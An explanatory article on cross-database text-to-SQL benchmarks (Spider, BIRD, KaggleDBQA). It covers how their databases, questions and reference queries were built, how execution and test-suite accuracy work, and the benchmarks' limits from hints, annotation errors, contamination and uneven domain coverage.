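# Text-to-SQL benchmarks across many databases: domain coverage, contamination and uneven difficulty

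## What a text-to-SQL benchmark measures

Text-to-SQL is the task of translating a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language of relational databases. It matters most to people who need figures from a database but do not write SQL. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) lists business analysts and product managers among them. A text-to-SQL benchmark is a fixed collection of questions, each paired with a database and a reference query, which is the SQL query stored as the right answer. Researchers give the questions to a model, run the queries it writes, and report the share that return the same result as the reference query. The best-known benchmarks, Spider (2018) and BIRD (2023), both pool databases from many unrelated subjects and express a system's performance as one percentage.

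### Tables, keys and queries

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each row of a table describes one thing, such as a customer, and each column holds one property of it, such as a city. An invented shop can manage with two tables, `customers` and `orders`:

| customer_id | name | city |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Porto |
| 2 | Bruno | Lisbon |
| 3 | Carla | Porto |

| order_id | customer_id | amount |
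|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 80 |
| 102 | 2 | 120 |
| 103 | 3 | 65 |
| 104 | 3 | 20 |

The `orders` table identifies each customer by a `customer_id` instead of repeating their name and city. This column is a foreign key, which means its values point to rows of another table. For example, order 103 has the value 3, which points to Carla's row. The schema describes the database's tables, columns, data types and the links between tables, but not the data stored in them.

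Suppose the shop's owner wants to know how many customers in Porto have placed an order of more than 50 euros. The city sits in one table and the amount in the other, so the query has to join them, which means placing each order beside the customer to whom its foreign key points:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT c.customer_id)
FROM customers AS c
JOIN orders AS o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE c.city = 'Porto' AND o.amount > 50;
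```

The join produces four rows, one for each order. The `WHERE` line drops order 102, because Bruno lives in Lisbon, and order 104, because 20 euros is too little. Orders 101 and 103 remain. `COUNT(DISTINCT ...)` then counts the different customers who placed them, Ana and Carla, and returns 2.

Writing even this short query requires several decisions. The writer has to match "in Porto" to the column `city` and "order of more than 50 euros" to the column `amount`, a step researchers call schema linking. The writer also has to notice that the question asks for the number of customers, which may differ from the number of orders.

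### What the model receives and returns

A model usually receives the schema as plain text, often with a few sample values, followed by the question. For the shop, the schema might look like this:

```
customers(customer_id INTEGER, name TEXT, city TEXT)
orders(order_id INTEGER, customer_id INTEGER, amount REAL)
orders.customer_id -> customers.customer_id
```

The model returns a query. Some systems let it explore the database first. In *LuthorSQL*, for example, Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent that could execute up to eight queries before giving its answer. The benchmark scores only the final query.

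BIRD also supplies hints as input. If the shop's owner had asked about "large" orders, the schema would not define "large", but a hint such as "large order refers to amount > 50" would. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023), which introduced BIRD, calls such hints external knowledge or evidence. In one of its banking questions, "weekly issuance" corresponds to the stored value `POPLATEK TYDNE`. In a medical database, a reader has to know that a haematocrit above the normal range means `HCT > 52`. Spider has no such hints because it leaves out questions that need knowledge from outside the database (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018, *Spider*).

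GPT-4 answered 54.89% of BIRD's test questions correctly with expert-written hints and 34.88% without them. A BIRD score with external knowledge therefore measures how well a model translates questions into SQL after an expert has explained the codes and formulas. Memon and colleagues remark that real users don't supply such hints.

### Execution accuracy

Comparing the text of two queries is a poor way to mark an answer. Swapping the two conditions in the `WHERE` line above changes the text and leaves the meaning untouched. Most benchmarks therefore run both queries and compare what comes back. Let *N* be the number of questions, *g* the reference query for a question, *q* the model's query and *D* the test database, and write *q(D)* for the result of running *q* on *D*. Execution accuracy is then

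```
EX = (1/N) × Σ 1[ q(D) = g(D) ]
```

where the sum runs over all questions and the bracket counts 1 if the results agree and 0 if they differ.

Scoring scripts differ in how they decide whether two query results agree. BIRD compares results as sets, so neither row order nor repeated rows matter. Li and colleagues chose this rule because their annotators could not agree on when an answer should remove duplicates. Some always wanted unique values for names and cities, while others wanted them only where the question mentioned "different" ones. Under this rule, a query can pass with its rows in the wrong order even when the question specifies an order, though Li and colleagues count such questions as less than 1% of BIRD. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026) found in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* that implementations differ in their treatment of columns, row order and empty results,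 so two figures for "execution accuracy" are not always comparable.

A more serious weakness is that a wrong query can return the right result by luck. Suppose a model answers the question about Porto with this:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM customers AS c
JOIN orders AS o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE c.city = 'Porto' AND o.amount > 50;
```

This query counts orders. It also returns 2 on the shop's data, because Ana and Carla each happen to have placed exactly one order above 50 euros. It is therefore scored as correct under execution accuracy.

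### Test-suite accuracy

The remedy is to run both queries on more than one database. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, proposed test-suite accuracy, which replaces the single database *D* with a set *S* of generated databases that share its schema:

```
TS = (1/N) × Σ 1[ q(D) = g(D) for every D in S ]
```

One extra database is enough to catch the faulty query. Let Carla's second order, number 104, be worth 70 euros instead of 20:

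| Query | Shop as above | Order 104 worth 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference query, `COUNT(DISTINCT c.customer_id)` | 2 | 2 |
| Model's query, `COUNT(*)` | 2 | 3 |

The model's query passes under execution accuracy and fails under test-suite accuracy.

It is hard to find databases that expose mistakes nobody has seen yet. Zhong and colleagues make many near copies of the reference query, each with one edit: a different number, a different text value, another comparison sign, another column, or a missing piece. For the Porto query, changing `>` to `>=` or deleting `DISTINCT` would be such edits. They then fill databases with random contents that respect the schema. They fill the tables that foreign keys point to before the tables that contain those keys, so that every reference leads to an existing row, and they mix in constants from the query and close variants of them, such as 50 and 51. They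 keep a database only if the reference query and some near copy return different results on it, and those two queries return the same results on every database already chosen.

On Spider's development set, the procedure produced an average of 94 near copies of each reference query. Running the queries on a single database missed 5% of the copies, while running them on 1,000 random databases per schema missed less than 1%. The search took about a week on 16 processors, but later evaluations need only the small suite of databases it selected.

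Test-suite accuracy is an approximation. Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database, and no general procedure can decide that. A query equivalent to the reference query will pass any suite, but a query that passes may still differ from the reference on some database outside the suite. The score is therefore an upper bound on the share of equivalent queries, and a tighter one than execution accuracy gives. In practice the bound seems close. In a review of 100 predictions on which test-suite accuracy disagreed with Spider's official score, which compared queries clause by clause, test-suite accuracy was right in all 100.

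BIRD nevertheless relies on execution accuracy, and *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes how fixed test databases can hide errors. In its example, the reference query counts the schools in a county with `COUNT(School)`, and the model's query uses `COUNT(CDSCode)`, the school's code. SQL skips empty values when it counts a column, so the results differ only if some school has no name. BIRD's databases average 549,000 rows, which makes accidental agreement less likely than in a shop with four orders, but size does not help if every school in the table has a name. The example also shows that the reference query can be the one at fault. In a county with three schools, one of them nameless, the reference query returns 2 and the "wrong" query returns 3, which is surely what the person asking wanted to know. Both scores measure agreement with the reference query, so they can be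 misleading when that query is wrong.

### Why a suite has many databases and separate parts

Many older datasets had a single database. ATIS, a dataset about flights, has 5,280 questions but only 947 distinct queries, because some questions are rewordings of others. Splitting the questions randomly puts some of the same queries in both the training and test sets, so a model can do well by matching a new wording to a query pattern from training. Systems had passed 80% on ATIS this way under the stricter measure, which requires the output to match the reference query.

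Yu and colleagues measured how much text-to-SQL accuracy depends on familiar databases. They split Spider in two ways, one that allowed questions about the same database in both training and test, and a cross-domain split in which no database appeared in both. TypeSQL, the best of five models when databases were shared, matched 33.0% of queries exactly in that setting but 8.2% in the cross-domain split. SQLNet fell from 18.3% to 12.4% and overtook it. These models are weak by present standards, and the size of the drop is a poor guide to how current ones would perform. The reason for the cross-domain split still applies, because a company that installs a text-to-SQL system will use it on its own tables, which the system has not seen before, and a test on familiar tables can rank the wrong system first for that use.

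Benchmarks usually come in three parts. Developers adjust a model on the training set, which includes the reference queries. The development set is public too, and most researchers use it to compare prompts and settings. Because they keep what scores well there, its figures tend to flatter a finished system. The organisers therefore hold back a hidden test set and do the scoring themselves. BIRD's parts are as follows:

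| Part of BIRD | Questions | Databases | Reference queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 9,428 | 69 | public |
| Development set | 1,534 | 11 | public |
| Hidden test set | 1,789 | 15 | kept by the organisers |

Li and colleagues designed BIRD's test databases themselves so that language models would not have seen them in training. Researchers who want a test score e-mail the team and usually hear back within ten days, according to the project's website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. This procedure is still in use, as Memon and colleagues report a hidden-test score from November 2026.

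A BIRD score is hard to interpret without knowing which evaluation set it came from, because the same system can score about eight points higher on the hidden test set than on the development set. Memon and colleagues' system, LuthorSQL, scores 60.17% on the development set and 68.03% on the test set. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 46.35% and 54.89%, respectively.

Benchmarks moved to many databases in stages. *Seq2SQL* (Zhong, Xiong and Socher, 2017) released WikiSQL, which has 80,654 questions over 24,241 tables from Wikipedia. Each table appears in only one split of the data, so models already had to handle unfamiliar columns. But every question concerns a single table, so no query needs a join. Spider added joins, grouping and nested queries, with 10,181 questions over 200 databases of about five tables each. Its databases average only around 2,000 rows, and its column names are clean. By 2023,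 the leading execution accuracy on Spider had risen from 53.5% to 85.3% in three years. In response, Li and colleagues built BIRD, which has 12,751 questions over 95 databases, with 33.4 gigabytes of often untidy data and the external knowledge needed to read it.

### Scores in late 2026

The best system that Li and colleagues tried in 2023, GPT-4 with a prompting method called DIN-SQL, scored 55.90% on BIRD's hidden test set. By July 2024, the top score on the leaderboard was 71.83%. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a post of 27 August for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the top score as 82%. This is consistent with the survey by Dave and colleagues, which covers methods up to March 2026 and lists Agentar-Scale-SQL's 81.67% as the strongest test result published by then.

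The top systems are mostly pipelines that use separate model calls to select columns, draft several queries, repair errors and vote on the outcome. BIRD also has a track for single trained models. *A new top score* (Pourreza and Kubik, 2025) explains that this track restricts elaborate preprocessing and agent frameworks but lets a model generate several queries and keep the most common result. Google led the track in November 2025 with 76.13%, using a specially trained Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its successor, Gemini-SQL2, has since reached 80.04%, compared with about 72.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 70.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. That score is within two points of the best pipeline. Small models have also improved. LuthorSQL, with 7 billion parameters and one graphics card, scores about as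 high as the leaders did at the start of July 2024.

Zhu and colleagues also report that their own model scored above the human score of 92.96%, but on a corrected question set rather than the hidden test set. The best system on the official test in August 2026 was still about eleven points below the human score.

BIRD's human score of 92.96% comes from the people who wrote its queries, data engineers and database students who had each answered at least nine of ten questions correctly in an entrance test. They worked through the material in ten batches. Experts corrected their mistakes on the first eight, which became the training and development sets. The last two became the test set, and the score is based on the annotators' first attempts at these batches, unaided and uncorrected. The team produced the reference queries for the test set afterwards. Two annotators independently wrote a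 query for each question, and experts resolved the disagreements.

So the figure measures how often a practised annotator's first draft agreed with the version the same team later adopted. The annotators had learned BIRD's conventions, including how to treat doubtful cases, through eight batches of corrected practice, so a competent analyst from elsewhere would probably score lower. The comparison between people and models is otherwise fair, since both answered the same hidden questions with the same hints. Without the hints, the annotators scored 72.37%, a drop of 20.59 points. GPT-4 lost almost exactly as much when Li and colleagues removed its hints.

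## How the databases are collected and the questions written

Building a suite such as Spider or BIRD is mostly manual work. People find or create databases, clean them, describe their columns, write questions and reference queries, check the pairs, and divide the databases into training, development and test sets. Yu and colleagues built Spider with 11 computer science students in about 1,000 hours, or roughly six minutes per question, including the work on the databases. Li and colleagues worked on BIRD from September 2022 to March 2023 and spent 97,654 US dollars, or about 7.66 dollars per question and query pair, funded by the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

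### Where the databases come from

Most companies keep their records in databases with many linked tables, but few publish them. Li and colleagues give privacy as the main obstacle. Both teams had to combine several sources:

| Benchmark | Source | Share of databases |
|---|---|---|
| Spider | Database courses, SQL tutorials, textbooks and data files from the web | about 70 of 200 (35%) |
| Spider | Schemas from the website DatabaseAnswers, filled with generated data | about 40 (20%) |
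| Spider | Wikipedia tables from WikiSQL, linked by the team | about 90 (45%) |
| BIRD | Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions and shared datasets | 32% of 95 |
| BIRD | The relational data repository of the Czech Technical University (CTU) in Prague | 48% |
| BIRD | Databases that the team built from open tables | 20% |

DatabaseAnswers offers over 1,000 data models, which describe tables and the links between them but hold no data. Yu and colleagues turned about 40 of these into working databases, filled them with an online data generator, and corrected the important fields by hand so that the contents looked natural.

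The databases built from WikiSQL have real contents and an invented structure. Yu and colleagues picked about 500 single tables from WikiSQL's development and test sets, grouped those on related subjects, and added foreign keys. Some groups needed an extra table. For instance, if one table lists musicians and another lists festivals, a third has to record which musicians played at which festivals, since a musician can play at several festivals and a festival can have several musicians. Altogether, the team supplied either the contents or the structure of about 130 of Spider's 200 databases.

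Almost half of BIRD comes from a collection intended for research on machine learning with linked tables, where a typical task is to predict whether a bank customer will repay a loan. Motl and Schulte (2015) describe the collection, a public server with 148 databases, in *The Prague Relational Learning Repository*. Of the 49 databases they list individually, they label 16 as synthetic, including all 12 in retail. Some are samples that database vendors made to demonstrate their software. Li and colleagues describe all of BIRD's databases as having real values, but given this source, that description deserves some caution for sales data.

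Several of BIRD's published questions can be traced to entries in the catalogue of the CTU Relational Learning Repository. A question about Czech petrol stations fits the records of a Czech debit card company that handles payments at petrol pumps. Questions about bank loans fit a set of loan records, those about patients' laboratory results fit a medical dataset on thrombosis, and those about forum posts fit a copy of a statistics forum.

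Li and colleagues report shares that imply a total of 76 databases from Kaggle and the CTU repository, but they also write that they took 80 from such platforms and built 15 for the hidden test set. Four of the databases they built probably ended up in the public part.

### Cleaning, keys and size

Yu and colleagues wanted Spider to test the translation of questions into queries without requiring systems to decipher cryptic names. They added missing foreign keys, replaced column names that made no sense, and spelled out abbreviations, so that `stu_id` became "student id". Their repository lists the cleaned names beside the original ones stored in the database, for example "country code" beside `CountryCode`. A system can use the cleaned name to interpret a question, but a query must contain the stored name to run.

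Li and colleagues left much of the messy data uncleaned because they wanted models to deal with it. In one of their examples, a salary column stores amounts as text, with "US$" in front and commas between the thousands. A query for the average salary has to remove these characters and convert the text to numbers before averaging them.

*KaggleDBQA* (Lee, Polozov and Richardson, 2021), a smaller benchmark, takes this policy furthest. It uses eight databases drawn at random from those on Kaggle that had a suitable format, a licence allowing republication, and documentation of their tables and columns. It keeps the original names and formatting. A school finance database, for example, has a column `t_fed_rev` for the total federal revenue that a school district receives through its state. Without the documentation, a reader could only guess what many of the columns hold.

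The three suites differ widely in size:

| | Spider | BIRD | KaggleDBQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 200 | 95 | 8 |
| Domains | 138 | 37 | 8 |
| Questions | 10,181 | 12,751 | 272 |
| Questions per database | 51 | 134 | 34 |
| Tables per database | 5.1 | 7.3 | 2.1 |
| Rows per database, according to Li and colleagues | 2,000 | 549,000 | 280,000 |

Spider's databases average 27.6 columns and 8.8 foreign keys. KaggleDBQA has far fewer links between tables, since three of its eight databases have only one table. People who share data on Kaggle often upload a single wide table, so real data from the web can be easier to join than a textbook example.

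The row counts in the table are probably averages per table, despite their label. *From Questions to Queries* (2025) lists the rows in every KaggleDBQA table, and they add up to about 4.75 million across 17 tables in eight databases. That averages 280,000 rows per table, which is the published figure, and 594,000 per database. If Li and colleagues counted BIRD's rows in the same way, an average BIRD database holds about four million rows. BIRD's storage size supports this estimate. Its 33.4 gigabytes come to about 350 megabytes per database, or about 640 bytes per row if a database has 549,000 rows and 90 bytes if it has four million. The smaller size is more plausible for rows of numbers and short text.

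Neither average describes a typical database well, because a few large databases raise both. Two tables, on pesticide tests and wildfires, hold 89% of KaggleDBQA's rows. BIRD's largest database, on donations, takes up 4.5 of the benchmark's 33.4 gigabytes.

### Who writes the questions

For Spider, eight students proficient in SQL wrote 20 to 50 questions per database, each together with its query, using a web tool that displayed the tables and ran their queries. They used no templates, but their queries for each database had to use every table at least once and cover a long list of SQL features, including sorting, grouping, joins and nested queries. These requirements give Spider a broad range of SQL, but they also encourage questions written mainly to use a particular feature, whether or not anyone would want the answer.

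The students also had to avoid vague questions. They could not ask for the most popular class at a university, because "popular" might refer to ratings or enrolment, so they asked for the class with the most students. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that real users ask ambiguous questions, but they left these out because a system would need to ask the user what was meant, and Spider has no such dialogue.

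BIRD used different people to write the questions and the SQL queries. First, six graduate students wrote a description file for every database, spelling out abbreviated table and column names and explaining coded values. Eleven native English speakers with university degrees and some knowledge of databases then wrote the questions, using these files and diagrams of the tables. To qualify, each had to write ten questions for each of three databases and have at least eight per database accepted by a vote of three experts. The team paid them 60 cents for each valid question. Data engineers and database students, whose scores became BIRD's human baseline, wrote the queries for a dollar per query.

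The separation matters because people who write a question with the query in mind tend to borrow the database's own words, which reduces schema linking to matching identical words. Lee and colleagues went further than BIRD to prevent this. Their 20 question writers did not need to know SQL and never saw the original column names. They read a short description of the database, the table names, a plain description of each column and ten sample rows per table, and were told not to copy phrases from the column headings. Each person wrote ten questions for each of two databases, in about an hour, for a 20-dollar gift card. Lee and colleagues wrote the SQL themselves.

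Lee and colleagues then measured how often the questions gave away the columns:

| Share of questions or values | Spider development set | KaggleDBQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that name every column used in the query's conditions | 39.2% | 8.7% |
| Columns in the output that the question names | 48.2% | 24.6% |
| Values in the query that appear in the question | 91% | 73.5% |

Of the writers' 400 questions, Lee and colleagues set aside 128 before testing any models: 51 yes/no or percentage questions, 46 about time, and 31 that they judged impossible to express in SQL. One discarded question was whether violent crime in Manchester had surged recently. SQL can handle many percentages and dates, but the models of 2021 had been trained on Spider, which had few or no questions of these kinds. The remaining 272 questions are therefore more like Spider's than the original 400 were. BIRD later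 included such calculations, and almost a quarter of its questions need arithmetic.

### How much names and wording matter

KaggleDBQA is also a rough test of how much Spider's cleaning helps a model. RAT-SQL, one of the best openly available systems at the time, matched 65.6% of reference queries on Spider's test set and 13.56% on KaggleDBQA, whose databases it had not been trained on.

Lee and colleagues then rewrote the column names by hand in Spider's style, so that `t_fed_rev` became "total federal revenue". Accuracy rose to 19.04%, recovering about five and a half of the 52 points the system had lost. The rest must come from other differences, such as the looser wording of the questions, the longer queries, and local conventions about what to return. For instance, a user who asks how many Japanese nuclear plants are "in preparation" wants those with the status `Under Construction`.

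Documentation was almost as useful as renaming. With the column descriptions, RAT-SQL reached 26.77% accuracy after training on the other seven databases and then on a few examples from the database under test. Cleaning the names as well added only about one percentage point.

The experiment used only 185 questions and tested RAT-SQL, which is far weaker than current models. Current models can probably guess many abbreviations without help, so the results give little idea of how large these effects are today. They do show that a suite with real tables can still be too easy if its questions repeat the column names.

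### Reference queries and their review

Both teams had a second person check each pair, but in different ways. For Spider, another annotator checked whether the question was clear and the query followed the team's conventions. Native English speakers then corrected the questions and paraphrased some, which is one reason Spider has 10,181 questions but only 5,693 distinct queries. The most experienced annotator decided the remaining doubtful cases, and a script ran every query to make sure it worked.

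Many questions have several correct queries, and a model learns less easily if similar questions lead to very different SQL. Yu and colleagues therefore told their annotators to use the same query pattern whenever several would work.

BIRD's second annotator did not see the first one's query. The team calls this procedure double-blind annotation:

1. Two SQL writers each write a query for the same question without consulting each other.
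2. The team runs both queries on the database.
3. If the results agree, the pair goes forward. If they differ, experts work through the queries with the writers until they reach a consensus.
4. Experts choose the query that best fits the question and runs efficiently, and store it as the reference query.

Li and colleagues argue that two skilled people are unlikely to produce the same wrong result on a large database. This argument is good for slips, such as a missing condition or a mistyped value, but weaker for misunderstandings. If a column description is wrong or a question is easy to misread, both writers may get the same wrong result. The experts then see no disagreement, and the error has to be caught in the final review.

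In that review, experts checked that every pair's query ran and returned something, and that the question and its external knowledge contained enough information to write the query. The team confirmed about 1,340 queries a week. Its three full-time experts were a database researcher, a doctoral student who specialised in text-to-SQL, and an engineer with more than ten years' experience. Other specialists helped without pay. If the three had done all the checking themselves, each would have had to approve about 90 pairs per working day, which would have left little time for a hard question on an unfamiliar subject.

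When a query returned no value during the review, the experts changed the question's conditions until it returned one. As a result, BIRD hardly tests whether a system can correctly report that nothing in the database fits the request, although users often ask for things that are not there.

Neither procedure removed all the errors. Yu and colleagues updated about 4% of Spider's development examples in June 2020. The BIRD team released a cleaner development set in September 2023, on which GPT-4's score rose from 46.35% to 49.15%, but *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* reports errors in 52.8% of 500 questions selected from that set. The team has since issued another revision, dated 6 November 2025, which changes questions, external knowledge and queries (BIRD, 2025). Development scores are therefore hard to compare unless each is reported with the version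 used.

### External knowledge as a design choice

Yu and colleagues left questions that need outside knowledge out of Spider. For example, they excluded a request for the employees who "report to John", because it requires knowing that reporting to someone means having that person as a manager. They also excluded questions about how long a person lived, because the answer requires subtracting the year of birth from the year of death.

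BIRD includes such questions and supplies a hint with them. Li and colleagues sort the knowledge into four kinds. The shares add up to more than 100% because a question can need several:

| Kind of knowledge | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What a stored value means | 70.1% | A basketball player who is a "center" has `C` in the column `pos` |
| Arithmetic | 24.5% | A percentage is one count divided by another, times 100 |
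| Knowledge of the field | 23.6% | A bank analyst knows how to calculate return on investment |
| Synonyms | 7.2% | "Women" corresponds to the stored value `F` |

Most of the knowledge is thus about what codes mean. *ClaimDB* (2026), a fact-checking benchmark that reuses BIRD's databases, describes another case. In the toxicology data, "+" marks a molecule as carcinogenic and "-" marks it as not carcinogenic, which no one could work out from knowing SQL alone.

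The hints make questions answerable and marking fairer when a term has no fixed definition. One question asks what percentage of certain posts belong to an "elder" user, and the reference query counts users over 65. Someone else might reasonably have chosen 60, and without a hint stating the annotator's cutoff, the benchmark would mark that query wrong.

The problem is that the annotators wrote the hints alongside the reference query, to record the knowledge they had used to write it. A hint therefore tends to name the column, value or formula that the answer needs, which is why BIRD's leaderboard labels it "oracle knowledge". Some hints are close to code. Li and colleagues found that ChatGPT had copied the formula `DIVIDE(SUM(spent), COUNT(spent))` from a hint straight into a query, although SQL uses a slash for division. Misread hints accounted for 17.6% of the 500 ChatGPT errors they examined.

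KaggleDBQA supplies the documentation that came with each database. In its pesticide data, for example, a question about how many samples come from other countries has to be answered from the column `origin`, although `country` looks like the more obvious choice. According to the documentation, `origin` contains 1 for samples from the United States, 2 for imports and 3 for unknown origin, so the query should count the rows with a 2. The model has to find this among the descriptions of 34 columns, whereas a BIRD hint would point directly to it.

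This is closer to how a company would work, because its staff can document a database once, before anyone uses the system, but cannot write hints for questions nobody has asked. BIRD's description files would support the same kind of test, since they cover whole databases, but most systems on its leaderboard use the hints for each question instead.

### Dividing the databases

The last step is to assign databases to the training, development and test parts. Yu and colleagues added six older datasets to Spider's training material, including GeoQuery, on United States geography, and Restaurants. These contributed 1,659 questions, and the final division was:

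| Part of Spider | Questions | Databases |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 8,659 | 146 |
| Development set | 1,034 | 20 |
| Test set | 2,147 | 40 |

BIRD's training and development databases are public, while its team designed the test databases itself. Differences between development and test scores may therefore reflect the kind of database as well as a system's ability to handle new ones. Systems tend to score higher on the hidden test set, so familiarity with public databases, which would raise development scores, is probably not the main influence. One possible explanation is that databases with newly standardised schemas are easier to query than those found on the web, by enough to hide any benefit from familiarity.

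Lee and colleagues questioned whether systems should be tested on a new database without any preparation. They reasoned that a company installing such a system would gladly spend an hour or two writing examples, and that an SQL expert can write 10 to 20 in an hour. KaggleDBQA therefore sets aside 30% of each database's questions (6 to 16) as training examples and tests on the rest. Adding only these examples raised RAT-SQL's accuracy from 13.56% to 17.96%. Scores in this setting give a buyer a better idea of what to expect after installation, but they are less useful for judging how a system handles a database it has never seen.

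### Realism and public exposure

Public databases are easy to obtain, and for the same reason a language model may have met them in training. How much a benchmark gives away depends on its sources:

| Source | What is realistic | What was public beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Courses, tutorials and textbooks | Links between tables, though often simplified for teaching | Structure, contents and often example queries |
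| DatabaseAnswers schemas with generated data | Structure | Structure |
| Linked Wikipedia tables | Contents | Contents |
| Kaggle | Contents, names and untidy formatting | Structure, contents and often users' code |
| CTU repository | Links between tables and, in the measured datasets, contents | Structure and contents |
| Databases built from open tables | Contents | At least some of the contents |

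Generated data best protect a database's contents from contamination, because nobody could have read them before, but they are also the least realistic. A data generator can produce plausible names and dates, but it will usually miss the gaps, inconsistent spellings and odd codes that accumulate when people use a database for years. Li and colleagues built BIRD to include those difficulties.

These databases come from very public sources. Motl and Schulte publish the CTU server's address with a guest username and password, so anyone can read all its databases. The Czech loan records come from a 1999 data-mining competition and are listed first among the "top datasets" on the CTU Relational Learning Repository's home page. Kaggle datasets are exposed in another way, because users share their analysis code alongside the data.

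Popular databases can also appear in more than one benchmark. Spider and BIRD each contain a database called `formula_1`, and the CTU repository offers one with Formula One results since 1950. A cross-domain split separates training and test databases within a benchmark, but a developer can still train on one benchmark and test on a closely related database in another.

A model gains less from having seen a database in training than from having seen the answers. A model trained on the loan records may recognise the Czech codes, but it must still write a query for a new question. However, the benchmarks also publish the questions and reference queries for their training and development parts. BIRD's creators at first allowed only non-commercial use because they feared that others would misuse such a large collection. In April 2024, after many requests, they switched to a licence that permits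 commercial use and redistribution, provided that users give credit and share their changes on the same terms. This made the data more useful to companies and copies more likely to spread.

BIRD's hidden test set is better protected from contamination, but not completely. Li and colleagues built its databases from real tables, so a model may have been trained on some of the values, though not on the new schema, questions or queries. Realistic contents that no model has been trained on require unpublished data, so later suites have used private company databases or regular releases of new material.

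## What the count of domains does and does not cover

Yu and colleagues count 138 domains in Spider, and Li and colleagues count 37 in BIRD. A domain is a label that a benchmark's creators choose for a database. The two teams did not work from a common list and drew the lines between subjects differently, so Spider may not cover nearly four times as many subjects as BIRD, as the counts would suggest.

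### How a database gets its domain

Spider's domain labels are narrow, such as college, club, TV show and government. Each label covers 1.4 databases on average, and most cover only one. Flight information is one of the few labels with several databases and more than 100 questions. Spider also raised the count by choosing Wikipedia tables from about 90 different domains for its 90 or so linked databases.

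BIRD has an average of 2.6 databases per domain label. *ClaimDB*, which reuses 80 of BIRD's databases, shows how much the number of domains depends on how narrowly they are defined. It keeps BIRD's labels almost unchanged as 36 narrow fields and groups these into 11 broad ones. For example, basketball, hockey, football, Formula 1 and the Olympics are five narrow fields within the broad field of sports.

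A larger collection can report fewer domains. *UNITE* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) merged eighteen public datasets with about 29,000 databases and reported "more than 12 domains". One of the eighteen is Spider, which has 138 domains, but *UNITE* lists it under the single heading "miscellaneous".

Different people also sort the same databases differently. *DBRouting* (Mandal, Patidar and colleagues, 2025) sorts BIRD's 11 development databases by hand and gives each its own field, while *ClaimDB* uses broad fields that reduce them to six. Some databases fit more than one field. *ClaimDB* places `sales_in_weather` under weather, though retail would also fit, and `student_loan` under finance, though education would also fit.

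Separate databases can also be more similar than their names suggest. Mandal and colleagues found the question "Count the number of accounts" paired with three Spider databases: one on a small bank, one on customers' card transactions, and one on documents and expenses.

The number of domain labels is therefore a poor measure of coverage. A reader learns more from how many databases and questions each label has, and whether they are in the part of the benchmark used for scoring.

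### BIRD's development set by field

The table below lists the 11 databases in BIRD's development set, with fields from *ClaimDB* and sizes from *DFIN-SQL* (2024). The last column shows the number of databases in each narrow field across the training and development sets combined.

| Broad field | Narrow field | Database | Tables | Columns in widest table | Databases in narrow field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
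| Economy | Banking | Czech bank | 8 | 16 | 1 |
| Economy | Finance | Card payments at petrol stations | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Education | Schools | California schools | 3 | 49 | 1 |
| Education | University | Student club | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Entertainment | Games | Card games | 6 | 74 | 2 |
| Entertainment | Cartoons | Superheroes | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| Health | Medical | Patient records on thrombosis | 3 | 44 | 1 |
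| Health | Chemistry | Toxicology of molecules | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Sports | Formula 1 | Formula 1 | 13 | 18 | 1 |
| Sports | Football | European football | 7 | 115 | 3 |
| Technology | Software | Statistics forum | 8 | 21 | 5 |

Every narrow field here has exactly one development database. Five of the 11 broad fields have none: transport, food and restaurants, government, environment, and labour. In the whole public part of BIRD, 17 of the 36 narrow fields have only one database. These counts may be off by one or two, because *ClaimDB* lists 82 databases but gives the total as 80.

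Retail is the largest narrow field in the public part, with eight databases, but all eight are in the training set, so the development score does not measure performance on retail. The closest development database covers card payments at petrol stations, which some people would call retail.

For healthcare, BIRD's development set has three tables of patient records for one disease. A good result on them is little evidence that a system can handle hospital billing, prescriptions or appointments, which other tables would hold under other codes. The toxicology database also falls under health, but it describes molecules, not patients. The training set has more health databases, including one on a mental health survey, but they do not count toward the score.

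A cross-domain split uses different databases for training and development, but both sets can still cover the same field. Six of the 11 development databases share a narrow field with at least one training database. For example, a model tested on European football may have trained on two other football databases and learned how such databases record matches and seasons. The other five databases, which cover a Czech bank, California schools, thrombosis, toxicology and Formula 1, have no such overlap. In Spider, most domain labels cover a single database, so a new database usually has a new label too.

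Dave and colleagues write that BIRD's wide range of fields keeps its evaluation from being biased toward any single one. No field dominates the average, but the average still may not represent each field or predict the result for a new database in one of them.

### Why questions on one database are not independent

The usual margin of error for a percentage assumes that the questions are independent. Venkat and Anjali (2026) point out in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* that questions on one database are not independent, because they share a schema and its conventions. For example, a model that misreads the "+" that marks carcinogenic molecules in BIRD's toxicology data will fail every question that depends on it, so ten such failures are closer to one piece of evidence about the model than to ten.

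Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average. If there are *m* questions per database and *r* is the correlation between the outcomes of two questions on the same database, then

```
design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r
```

When *r* is 0, sharing a database makes no difference, and the design effect is 1. When *r* is 1, a model gets either all or none of a database's questions right, and the design effect is *m*, so each database counts as a single question. With *N* questions in total and an accuracy of *p*, the standard error, or the typical sampling error in the score, is

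```
SE = √( p × (1 − p) / N × design effect )
```

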